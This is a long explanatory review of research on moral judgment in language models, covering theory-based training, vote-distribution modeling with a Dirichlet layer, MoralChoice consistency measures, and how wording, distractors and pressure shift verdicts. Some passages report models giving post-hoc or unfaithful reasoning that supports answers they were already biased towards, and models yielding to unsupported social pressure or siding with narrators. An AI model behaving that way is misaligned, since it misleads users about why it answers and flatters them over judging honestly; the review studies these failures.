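Even a coarse reason can help a model predict verdicts. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (2025) trained two language models to produce intermediate steps, such as the moral foundation at stake, before a rule of thumb or a judgment. Adding moral foundations improved the performance of one of them, Mistral-7B, in every setting.

A more ambitious aim is to teach a model a whole ethical theory. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2025) used the 680 ambiguous scenarios of Scherrer and colleagues, including the one about the dying mother. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through each as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, who asks what an act shows about a person's character. If a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again, for example, the utilitarian reasoning favours killing him and the other two favour refusing. An and Du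 then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a formula scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The formula gave 3 points for choosing the action the theory favours, subtracted 1 for choosing the other, and added 0.3 for each keyword associated with the theory, up to 2 points for keywords.

Training used 119 scenarios where the theories disagreed, and testing used 50 others, with no theory named in the test prompt. The utilitarian score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological score from 0.207 to 0.657. Training for virtue ethics did not improve its score, which started at 0.586.

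So the training did carry over to unseen cases, but by less than the score of 0.964 might suggest. An and Du calculate how often the model picks the action each theory favours, then report scores from a softmax over the three rates, which can exaggerate differences. With a softmax temperature of 0.1, for instance, agreement rates of 0.80, 0.45 and 0.45 would become scores of about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. They also reported the best score reached on the test cases at any point in training, and the deontological model got worse after its peak. A model may also have raised its utilitarian score by leaning towards the second action. Deontology favours the first action in 74.7% of their scenarios and utilitarianism in 58.5%, so when the two disagree, utilitarianism favours the second action more often than not.

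Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that training on examples of good behaviour was often not enough, and that teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others was more effective. Training on conversations in which Claude advises someone in an ethically difficult situation also improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like those conversations.

Another experiment from Anthropic is directly relevant to the problem of the bear and the child, where two people give the same verdict for different reasons. The researchers trained models on documents that set out different values, then on identical examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then applied the value from its own documents to new areas such as art and transport. Because the examples were the same, the difference must have come from the stated reasons. This is good evidence that reasons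 can affect what a model learns from a verdict, although preferences about cheese are very different from moral dilemmas.

Rewarding good arguments without checking their conclusions worked less well. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, took 156 dilemmas from nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that, as encoded, the two duties in each could not both be met. A small Gemma model wrote eight arguments on each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs, and training rewarded the winners. The model judged human-written arguments reasonably well. When people strongly preferred one argument and the model gave a consistent answer, it agreed with them 93.3% of the time.

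After training, the model was more decisive. On ambiguous scenarios, swapping the order of the options changed its verdict 6.6% of the time, down from 14.3%. But in 44.0% of cases it still sided with whichever party told the story, compared with 45.3% before. It accepted questionable premises in users' requests slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%), and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its prose changed more than its judgment did, as it used "must" and "should" much more often whichever theory it was arguing from.

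De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained one size of model and ran each version once, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Two variants of the training made the model more consistent but no less inclined to side with the narrator. A likely reason the results differ from Anthropic's is that Anthropic's training tied explanations to actions its researchers considered better, while the Gemma model could win with a well-made argument for either side.

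### Do the stated reasons affect the verdict?

A model trained on arguments will write arguments, but those arguments may not affect its verdicts. In Kaleido, the considerations determine the verdict through the formula, while the written explanations come from a separate task and have no effect on it. Sorensen and colleagues call an explanation a "post-hoc rationale". A language model that writes its argument first could be using it to reach the verdict, because each new word depends on the words before it, but its answer could also have been fixed from the start.

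In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 scenarios in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. They asked for the reasons either before or after the decision. Models saved the larger group more often when they reasoned first, scoring 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.64 when they decided first. Asking for reasons first therefore changed the decisions, though the extra writing might have had this effect whatever the reasons were.

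Unexpectedly, models appealed more to consequences when they gave their reasons after deciding, even though those decisions saved fewer people. The reasons and decisions can still be consistent, since saving one child instead of two elderly people can be defended by the years of life at stake. But the pattern suggests that some of the explanations were justifications found after the fact. Reasons given beforehand also matched the decisions more closely. Samway and colleagues caution that this does not establish what caused the decisions.

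Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for mismatches between arguments and choices in more than 600 responses from 13 models. They used the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' arguments, while most adults reason at around stage four. Arguments and choices mostly went together, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, but some mid-sized models combined higher-stage arguments with choices the researchers linked to lower stages. This mismatch is weak evidence of empty reasoning, because Kohlberg graded people's arguments rather than their choices, and someone at any stage might defend either side of a dilemma.

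More direct evidence comes from outside morality. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes give different facts for two versions of a question so that their reasoning supports an answer they were already biased towards. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests whether the network's internal activity already contains an answer before the model writes any reasoning, and uses steering to see whether that early answer controls the final one.

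Researchers could run a simpler version of this test on moral arguments. They could let a model argue that lying about the dinner is fine because the truth would hurt the friend. They could then edit the argument so that the friend wants an honest opinion before opening a restaurant, and ask the model for its verdict. If it still approved of the lie, its original argument probably had little influence on its verdict. The results might be mixed, since Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that explicit deliberation made verdicts on Reddit dilemmas only a little more stable.

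## How can a model tell human disagreement from its own ignorance?

A majority label leaves out the spread of opinion as well as the reasons for a verdict. A network trained on all the votes can predict that people are split over an act, but it needs a separate way to indicate when it can't predict what people think.

Lourie and colleagues designed Scruples with this problem in mind. The dataset contains 32,766 forum anecdotes and keeps the full count of votes on each, for a total of 626,714 votes. It also has 10,000 dilemmas, each a pair of short actions taken from the anecdotes' titles. Five paid workers chose the less ethical action in each pair. In one pair, all five thought it worse to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in the library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs.

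Training the network on soft labels, the share of the vote each verdict received for an anecdote, preserves the spread of votes, but the network still outputs only one number per verdict.

### Why one vote per story is never enough

A single output of 0.5 doesn't show whether the community is divided or the network is ignorant. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) explains why ordinary training data cannot separate the two. In the paper's example, a network looks at X-rays and gives a 50% chance that a bone needs a cast. All the scans with this output might be ambiguous, so that any doctor could decide either way. Or half might show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, and the network can't tell them apart.

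With one doctor's opinion per scan, half the labels will be "cast" whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, however many scans there are. A second, independent opinion on each scan reveals the difference, because doctors will disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and on none of the clear ones. The same is true of moral verdicts, so the data must include at least two independent votes on the same story, and the network needs an output that can use them.

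### The Dirichlet-multinomial layer

Let p be the share of the community that would call an act wrong. Nobody observes p directly. Researchers see N votes, of which y are "wrong". If each voter is an independent random draw from the community, the chance of that result is

P(y | p) = C(N, y) p^y (1 − p)^(N − y),

where C(N, y) is the number of different orders in which the votes could arrive.

An ordinary network outputs one guess for p. Lourie and colleagues changed the last layer so that the network outputs a distribution over the possible values of p. With two verdicts, this is a beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean is a / (a + b), and for a given mean, the distribution is narrower when a + b is larger. The probability of the observed votes is the average of the formula above over all values of p, weighted by the beta distribution.

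Taking the votes one at a time makes this average easy to calculate. After n votes, of which k were "wrong", the probability that the next vote is "wrong" is

(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Each vote changes the prediction for the next one, but only slightly if a + b is large. The probability of the whole count is C(N, y) times the product of the predicted probabilities of all N votes.

With more than two verdicts, a Dirichlet distribution takes the place of the beta. It has one parameter α_j for each verdict j, and the same reasoning leads to the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood:

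P(Y | α) = [Γ(N + 1) Γ(A) / Γ(N + A)] × ∏_j [Γ(Y_j + α_j) / (Γ(Y_j + 1) Γ(α_j))].

Here Y_j is the number of votes for verdict j, A is the sum of the α_j, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The training penalty is minus the logarithm of this probability, added up over all the stories. In words, the network pays a high price when it gave a low probability to the way the votes actually fell. (The paper prints Γ(N) and Γ(Y_j) where the standard formula has Γ(N + 1) and Γ(Y_j + 1). This looks like a slip, and it would not affect what the network learns, because these terms don't depend on its output.)

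The change to the network is small. The last layer still produces a score z_j for each verdict, and α_j is e raised to that score. Softmax divides each α_j by their total, which gives the mean of the Dirichlet distribution. The new layer also keeps the total, which softmax discards. Softmax turns two scores of 0 and two scores of 3.91 into the same probabilities, 0.5 each, but the first pair gives a = b = 1 and the second gives a and b of about 50.

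### Two distributions with the same mean

Beta(1, 1) treats every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Beta(50, 50) puts about 95% of its weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

| | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Chance that one voter says "wrong" | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two voters agree | 67% | 50.5% |
| Chance that ten voters are unanimous | 18% | 0.3% |
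| Chance that ten voters split five to five | 9% | 23% |

For Beta(1, 1), the chance that ten voters all say "wrong" is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on up to 10/11, which cancels to 1/11. They are equally likely to all say "not wrong", so the chance of unanimity is 2/11, or about 18%. For Beta(50, 50), the product runs from 50/100 to 59/109 and is about 0.15%, so the chance of unanimity is about 0.3%.

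If all ten real voters condemn the act, the penalty is 2.4 for a network that output Beta(1, 1) and 6.5 for one that output Beta(50, 50). If the voters split five to five, the penalties are 2.4 and 1.45, so the narrower distribution does better. A network that is repeatedly trained on unanimous votes for stories it can't tell apart will learn to give wide distributions for them. With only one vote per story, the two distributions would always get the same penalty, as in the X-ray example.

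A Beta distribution with both parameters below 1 comes closer than Beta(1, 1) to the case where everybody agrees and only the direction is unknown, because it puts more of its weight near 0 and 1. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), ten voters would be unanimous about 77% of the time.

Ahdritz and colleagues divide entropy in the same way, starting from the entropy of the mean prediction, which is 1 bit for both distributions in the table. The average entropy over the possible values of p is due to disagreement, and the rest is due to ignorance. Disagreement accounts for 0.99 bits for Beta(50, 50) but only 0.72 bits for Beta(1, 1), where ignorance accounts for the other 0.28. The test for wording instability uses the same subtraction, with different phrasings in place of different values of p.

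### When the spread can be trusted

Ahdritz and colleagues also prove that such a division is accurate if, among all the stories for which a network gives the same distribution over p, the true shares follow that distribution. The disagreement part is then right on average, and the ignorance part measures how much the true shares vary among those stories. Ignorance here means that the network does not distinguish between stories that people judge differently. Several independent votes per story are enough to check the condition approximately, and two are enough for some measures of uncertainty.

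The Dirichlet layer does not guarantee that the condition holds. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, studied networks trained to output distributions over probabilities. They concluded that the networks' measures of ignorance are only relative, so one could use them to rank stories from less to more uncertain but not to determine how ignorant the network is. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) reports that when each case has a single outcome, no penalty seems to encourage honest reports of ignorance the way cross-entropy encourages honest probabilities.

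Scruples avoids part of this difficulty because its penalty scores several votes on a story together. But no penalty on the training stories forces a network to predict a wide distribution for a story unlike any of them, so the network could give a narrow and badly wrong answer when a warning would be most useful.

### The best attainable score

Even a perfect predictor would lose points on divisive stories. If 60% of a community would condemn an act, most of a randomly chosen group of five voters would still not condemn it about 32% of the time, and a prediction of "wrong" would then count as an error. Lourie and colleagues therefore compare their networks with an imaginary oracle that is given the true shares for every story but not which people happened to vote.

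BEST (Bayesian Estimated Score Terminus) estimates the oracle's score, since the true shares are unknown. Treating the observed shares as exact would make the oracle look too good, because a vote of seven to nothing would count as certain unanimity. BEST first fits one Dirichlet distribution to the vote counts of the whole dataset, which captures how divided the community usually is. For each story, it then adds the votes to that distribution's parameters. If the fitted distribution were Beta(1, 1), seven votes to nothing would give Beta(8, 1), whose mean is 0.89. Finally, BEST averages the oracle's score over the plausible values of the true shares.

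In simulations with known shares and vote counts like those of the anecdotes, the estimate was off by 0.1% for accuracy and 0.6% for F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms. With only three votes per story, the errors rose to 1.1% and 3.1%.

The table gives the test results for RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. Lower is better for cross-entropy, and higher is better for F1.

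| | Anecdotes, cross-entropy | Anecdotes, F1 | Dilemmas, cross-entropy | Dilemmas, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 1.046 | 0.305 | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Dirichlet layer | 1.030 | 0.302 | 0.566 | 0.783 |
| People | – | 0.490 | – | 0.804 |
| BEST estimate | 0.742 | 0.707 | 0.498 | 0.846 |

The new layer closed about 5% of the cross-entropy gap to the oracle on the anecdotes and 14% on the dilemmas. Most of these modest gains probably came from using all the votes. When Lourie and colleagues trained an ordinary softmax layer on soft labels, it matched the Dirichlet layer's cross-entropy on the development data in both parts of Scruples. The Dirichlet layer adds the spread, but these scores don't test it because they depend only on the mean. Researchers have since compared far larger language models with full distributions of verdicts, as *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* does with 22,451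 newer posts from the same forum.

### Opinion or mistake?

The Scruples method treats every vote as a sincere opinion, but a vote against the majority might also be a mistake. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) built a statistical model that allows for such mistakes. Their task is to judge whether a text expresses a given moral foundation, such as care, not whether an act is wrong. They used more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people, covering tweets, news excerpts and Reddit comments.

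Their model assumes that each text has one true answer, which nobody sees, and that each annotator has their own error rates. It estimates both together. By these estimates, the average annotator misses 52.7% of the texts that express a given moral concern and wrongly flags 10.1% of those that don't. Suppose three such annotators read a text and only one finds care in it. If half of all texts expressed care, the probability that this one does would be 0.62, so the lone annotator would probably be right.

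Skorski and Landowska then added three language models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) as annotators. The models missed only 19.4% on average, wrongly flagged 16.1%, and typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators. The ranks are less impressive for the Reddit comments, where the models were compared with only six people.

These figures show better moral perception only if there is one true answer. In one comment, a reader urges someone whose cat has been taken to report the theft to the police. No annotator marked any moral language in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority, the last because of the appeal to the police. Skorski and Landowska count this as a human miss, and an outside expert agreed with the models in most of a selection of similar cases. But informed readers could easily differ over whether telling someone to call the police expresses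 respect for authority. If they do, the model has treated a real difference of opinion as annotator error. The 0.62 above is the probability that an answer is correct, not the share of readers who would give it.

Falk and Lapesa (2025), in *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, tried to predict the spread of annotators' labels. They used tweets and Reddit comments labeled for moral foundations, and arguments labeled for values such as politeness. They trained one RoBERTa model on soft labels and, for comparison, averaged the outputs of five copies trained on majority labels from different random starting points. They checked whether the models' predictions had higher entropy on texts that annotators disagreed about.

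| Correlation with human entropy | Soft labels | Majority labels, five copies |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Reddit comments | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Tweets | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Soft labels helped, though not by much on the tweets, but with them the network often gave uncertain predictions for Reddit comments on which the annotators agreed. Each text had only three to five annotations, so the human entropies are rough estimates, and even a perfect model would not reach a correlation of 1.

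Falk and Lapesa call the entropy of a network's output "model uncertainty", but high entropy could reflect either a divided public or gaps in what the network has learned. The five copies' outputs offer one way to tell which. If every copy gives 0.5, they all predict that people are divided, whereas outputs ranging from 0.1 to 0.9 mean that the training data did not determine the answer. Averaging the outputs, as this comparison did, hides the difference.

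### How sure the voters are

A narrow distribution around 0.5 means that the network predicts a near-even split with little uncertainty, but it does not measure how certain the voters are. Chen and colleagues estimated voters' certainty from the wording of their comments, then ran an experiment to test whether this certainty influences people separately from the split. Each of 2,159 participants judged two dilemmas from the forum and rated their own confidence. They then saw how divided the forum was, how certain each side was, both, or neither, and judged again.

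Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see how opinion split, how certain each side was, both, or neither. A judgment weakened if the person switched verdict or lost confidence. This happened to 5.3% of judgments among those who saw neither, 15.9% among those who saw the split, 10.6% among those who saw each side's certainty, and 12.1% among those who saw both. Because the assignment was random, the displays must have caused these differences. The same displays also made other participants more confident.

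Further comparisons suggest why the effects of the two kinds of information don't simply add up. Participants who saw only the split weakened their judgments 27.3% of the time if they turned out to be in the minority and 7.9% if they were in the majority. Participants who saw both kinds of information were still less likely to weaken their judgments when their own side was more certain, but the other side's certainty no longer had a clear effect. This evidence is less secure than the main result because participants chose which side they were on.

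A model could therefore predict the vote shares perfectly and still miss part of what people respond to. The experiment also implies that a system meant only to describe opinion can change users' own verdicts by telling them that the public is divided.

### Whose votes, and how many?

The formula behind the Dirichlet layer assumes that votes are independent, but forum users can read one another's comments. Lourie and colleagues tried to limit the problem by counting only direct replies to the original post. *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (Goglia, Vega and Gandelli, 2025) compared comments posted before and after the forum announced the majority verdict in more than 6,000 threads. Later commenters tended to move away from the announced verdict, though they usually kept its positive or negative direction. Some of the shift could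 come from different people arriving late rather than from the verdict's influence, but in either case the votes are not repeated draws from one fixed group.

That group also differs from the public. Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026), in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, identified 105,376 users of the forum who had consistently stated their gender and age. About 69% were women, and the median year of birth was 1998. Commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to clear a poster of their own gender, after adjusting for other factors, so the makeup of the forum has some effect on its verdicts. Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025), in *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, found that a representative sample of 510 Americans reported similar kinds of dilemmas. This suggests that the forum covers typical subjects, but it doesn't show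 that the wider public would reach the same verdicts. A network can therefore assign justifiably high confidence to an even split on the forum, even when the country isn't evenly split.

Small numbers of votes are a further problem, since the median anecdote has only eight. With a Beta(1, 1) prior, a four-to-four vote gives Beta(5, 5), which leaves about a 10% chance that the true share lies outside 0.25 to 0.75. A network can partly make up for this by learning from thousands of similar stories, but researchers need more votes on a particular story to check the network's answer for it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) examined how many raters are needed to compare AI systems reliably. When individual raters' behavior was modeled more realistically, the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20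 on another.

More votes won't help if people interpret the same text differently. For *Interpretation modeling* (2023), annotators wrote down what they thought a sentence implied. One sentence accused South Africa's ruling party, the ANC, of using its majority to put Marxist policies first. One annotator thought its author was defending apartheid, while another saw only a remark about economic priorities. For just 14.42% of the sentences, all annotators agreed that the author was passing some kind of judgment.

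The Dirichlet layer would represent misunderstandings of this kind as lasting moral disagreement, although a clearer text might remove them. Falk and Lapesa found signs of this, since a text's complexity predicted disagreement better than its emotional tone, irony or loaded words did. Researchers could test for it by asking voters what happened in the story before asking who was wrong. If voters who give the same account disagree less than the full group, part of the disagreement came from how people read the story rather than from their values.

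## What do a language model's answers to moral questions reveal?

A language model can give different answers to the same moral question because it samples each reply at random and because the question's wording changes how likely each reply is. Scherrer and colleagues designed their 2023 survey, MoralChoice, to measure these two kinds of variation separately. Researchers have since altered the scenarios, the instructions and the surrounding text to see which verdicts stay the same.

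### The MoralChoice measures

For a scenario x, the *action likelihood* is the total probability of every string s that amounts to choosing action a:

p(a | x) = Σₛ p(s | x).

Of the three templates behind the six question forms, one asks for the letter A or B, another asks the model to copy out the action it would take, and another asks whether it prefers one action to the other, yes or no. The *marginal action likelihood* averages over the forms z:

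p̄(a) = Σ_z p(z) p(a | z).

Here p(z) is the weight of each form, which is 1/6 in the survey. Ideally the weights would match how often real users ask in each form, but nobody knows those frequencies. Scherrer and colleagues point out that other weights could lead to other conclusions.

*Action entropy* measures how undecided the model is in a single form:

H(z) = −Σₐ p(a | z) log₂ p(a | z).

Putting p̄ into the same formula gives the *marginal action entropy*, and the mean of the six values of H(z) is the *average entropy per question form*. These are the two entropies used earlier to detect wording instability. *Question-form consistency* turns that comparison into a single score, based on how far the probabilities in each form are from the average:

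C = 1 − (1/6) Σ_z Σₐ p(a | z) log₂ [p(a | z) / p̄(a)].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when a form gives exactly the average probabilities and grows as they move apart. With equal weights, the mean divergence equals the marginal entropy minus the average entropy, so

C = 1 − (marginal action entropy − average entropy per form).

### One average, three models

In the case of the dying mother, an undecided model and a model that always picks the first option both assign an average probability of 0.5 to refusing, but their consistency scores are very different.

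The undecided model is evenly split in every form, which matches the average, so each divergence is 0 and consistency is 1. For the first-option model, the divergence in each form is 1 × log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1, so consistency is 0. The table adds a third model, which leans towards the first option without always choosing it.

| | Undecided | First-option | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of refusing, refusal listed first | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
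| Probability of refusing, refusal listed second | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Marginal action likelihood | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Marginal action entropy (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Average entropy per form (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Question-form consistency | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |

The leaning model usually refuses in one order and usually assists in the other. Scherrer and colleagues set lenient thresholds, a consistency of 0.6 and an average entropy of 0.7, so a model that behaved like this in every scenario would narrowly count as both consistent and certain.

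The number of samples also affects measured consistency. With ten answers per form, a truly undecided model will sometimes refuse six times in one form and four times in another by chance, and such variation lowers its measured consistency to about 0.94 on average. A form with no usable answer counts as 0.5, so a model that never gave a usable answer would look exactly like the undecided one. In the scenarios with a clear answer, however, most models gave unusable replies less than 1% of the time.

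### What 28 models answered in 2023

Scherrer and colleagues based their scenarios on Bernard Gert's ten moral rules, such as "do not deceive" and "do your duty". For the clear scenarios, they used GPT-4 to generate situations in which one action follows a rule and the other breaks it, such as a driver stopping for a pedestrian or accelerating. Three annotators checked each scenario, and 687 remained. For the ambiguous scenarios, they wrote 100 examples by hand, used an older OpenAI model to generate more in the same style, and kept 680.

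The survey covered 28 models from seven companies and was run in May and June 2023. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios, and most were unsure in the ambiguous ones. There were some odd exceptions involving games and sports. In one, at least seven models strongly preferred faking a foul in basketball to playing fairly.

Some of the smallest models showed uncertainty even in the clear scenarios, for different reasons. OpenAI's small models gave firm answers to each form of a question, but the answers changed with the template and the order of the options. Small models from Google and the BigScience project gave uncertain answers to every form.

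Seven models, most of them large commercial ones, clearly preferred one option even in the ambiguous scenarios. Their marginal entropy averaged 0.7 bits, which is roughly equivalent to an 80–20 split between two options. Four of them (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) also tended to prefer the same option as each other. The correlation between any two of these four was at least 0.75, but their correlations with models in a mostly open-source cluster were at most 0.28.

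It is less clear that these models were too decisive. The annotators never said which action they preferred in the ambiguous scenarios, so the researchers alone judged them ambiguous. In one scenario, a friend offers to write your final paper for money. In another, your employer is using banned pesticides, and you can expose this or keep quiet. A firm answer to either seems reasonable. To show that an 80–20 split is overconfident, one would have to compare it with how confident people are.

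Later models are more decisive. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, put 302 of the ambiguous scenarios to 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The median probability of the rule-breaking action was below 0.5 for 19 of the models. At most companies, newer models favored following the rules more strongly than older ones did, often giving the rule-breaking action a probability below 0.25. The widespread uncertainty of 2023 was therefore partly due to the models of that time.

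### Which changes should leave a verdict alone?

A good judge's verdict depends on the facts of the case. Someone who condemns a speeding driver should reconsider on learning that a dying child was in the back seat. One way to decide whether a change of verdict counts against a model is to ask whether anybody could defend the new verdict by pointing to what changed. Learning that a person had made a promise could justify judging their act wrong, but a change in the order of the answer options could not.

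People disagree about whether some changes to a moral question should affect the answer. Many think family ties can justify breaking a rule, while a strictly impartial moral theory gives them no weight. If a model changes its verdict when a stranger becomes the user's daughter, this shows that the model responds to family ties, but it is not evidence that the model is unreliable.

Changing an irrelevant detail in a moral question proves little unless it flips more verdicts than repeating the question unchanged. The small edits that van Nuenen and Sachdeva made to Reddit dilemmas did not flip more, so they do not count against the models. When the same question was repeated, GPT-4.1's verdicts changed least among the four models and DeepSeek V3's changed most.

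### Instructions and unrelated text

Changing the instructions had a larger effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where developers put standing instructions. This changed 22.5% of verdicts on average, 11% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for GPT-4.1. Where the instructions appear is no reason to change a moral verdict, so these changes count against the models. Asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, but these changes are easier to excuse because explaining first lets the model reason before it decides.

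These rates probably overstate what would happen with typical stories. The comparison used 100 unedited stories, divided equally among four reference verdicts, so half had a verdict that blamed everybody or nobody. Such verdicts were rarer in the full set and were also the least stable. Still, GPT-4.1's 39% rate is far too high to come from its ordinary variation.

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated passages and pictures before moral questions. They took the idea from experiments in which people were more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, though critics dispute the validity of such experiments. The 30 passages described pleasant, neutral or unpleasant things, such as a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. In the MoralChoice tests, the word "Later"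 linked the passage to the scenario that followed. The 30 pictures generally had weaker effects than the passages.

In the ambiguous MoralChoice scenarios, the passages shifted the probability of an action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model. In the clear scenarios, unpleasant passages lowered the probability of the right action by as much as 30 points, in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The difference between unpleasant and neutral passages was at most about 9 points for any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding text of any kind rather than from the unpleasant content.

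The mood of the passage affected answers more when models judged other people's behavior. On 500 situations from the Norm Bank, Delphi's training set, unpleasant passages raised the probability that a small Gemma model would answer "wrong" by 48 percentage points compared with no passage, and by 53 compared with neutral passages. On longer Reddit stories, the passages still changed the probabilities, but in no consistent direction.

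Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect, and it made some models more sensitive to it. But three of the four main models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and Shaw and colleagues found consistently smaller effects in GPT-4.1, so the largest figures are a poor guide to the strongest models.

One reasoning trace suggests how an irrelevant passage can affect an answer. After reading about a roommate who didn't value cleanliness, a small Qwen model reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could influence the decision. It was predicting what an irritated person would do. The researchers wanted a moral choice, but MoralChoice asks "which of the following would you do?" about a character called "you", so the model's interpretation is understandable.

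### Viewpoint and tone

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed the point of view of the forum stories in two ways. A third-person version, which calls the narrator "the main person", flipped 27.3% of verdicts, and a first-person version without the forum's slang flipped 21.3%. Two reviewers checked 100 edited stories, including some with other kinds of edits, and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

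Still, not every flip is necessarily a mistake. The first-person version ends with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question of whether the narrator is an "asshole". Someone who forgets to pass on a message is at fault but may not deserve the insult. A third-person version also removes some of the narrator's own voice, which can be evidence of their attitude. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their rewrites may subtly change how prominent a person's intentions are.

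The researchers also added short remarks meant to sway the models, and these flipped 10.8% of verdicts. In one story, a man asks his girlfriend whether she is sure she wants tea, because caffeine makes her severely anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. On average, self-justification of this kind raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and saying that other people disapproved raised it by 4.3 points.

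Neither effect is clearly a fault. Other people's disapproval is weak evidence that the narrator behaved badly, since those people may know things the story leaves out. A man who worries that he upset his girlfriend also differs from one who is sure he did nothing wrong, though the difference hardly seems large enough to reverse the verdict.

### Consequences, suffering and family

Sauter and Schirmer studied changes to scenarios that psychologists know to affect human judgment. They had GPT-4o rewrite the scenarios in up to three ways and reviewed the results. One version spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, such as preventing greater loss of life. Another described the suffering vividly, with details such as terrified screams. A third replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, so that "hostages" became "your family".

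Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. No comparison version added irrelevant words, so some of this shift could be due to extra text of any kind, as with Llama's reaction to the neutral passages. But the shift was about the same size whatever a model's starting point, which suggests that the models were responding to the content. If extra text simply pushed answers towards 50–50, the models that followed the rules most firmly should have moved the most.

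Some moral theories accept family ties as a reason and others reject them, so responding to them does not count against a model. The response to consequences is harder to defend, because the rewrites were meant to make the outcomes explicit without changing them. A judge who had already taken those outcomes into account would have had no reason to change their answer.

People's answers also shifted. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 scenarios to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of any scenario. Relationships had the largest effect on people (12.2 points), followed by vivid suffering (10.5) and consequences (8.3), while consequences had the largest effect on most models.

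Models that agreed with people on the original scenarios did not necessarily change their answers on the same scenarios as people did. GPT-4o mini matched the human answer in 65% of the original scenarios, and an older Mistral-based model matched it in only 35%. Yet the older model's shifts correlated more strongly with people's for consequences (0.52 against 0.40) and for suffering (0.61 against 0.50). These correlations are very rough. If the 132 people were divided evenly among the four versions, about 33 answered each one, and the measured human shift for a single scenario could have a standard error of around 12 points, as large as the average effect.

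Sauter and Schirmer also increased and reduced this sensitivity in one small Llama model by steering its internal activity. They suggest that a legal system might need to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need to take relationships into account, so no single level of sensitivity would suit both.

### Pressure to change an answer

Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested whether models are better at accepting correction than at resisting bad advice. They gave nine models, from a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to GPT-4o, 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, all recast as a choice between options A and B. A note before the question stated, without argument, that experts or most respondents favored one of the options.

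On factual questions, the most strongly worded notes corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and overturned 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and overturned 37.1%. Kim and Flanigan divide the correction rate by the overturn rate for each model, and this ratio averages 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones. They conclude that models can filter social pressure on factual questions but follow it blindly on moral ones.

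This comparison has a serious problem because, before any pressure, the models' moral answers matched the answer key only 50.3% of the time, about what guessing would achieve. If a model is guessing, its right answers are no firmer than its wrong ones, so we should expect a ratio near 1. The low score is also suspicious, since the best specially trained network of 2020 averaged 71% on the ordinary ETHICS test.

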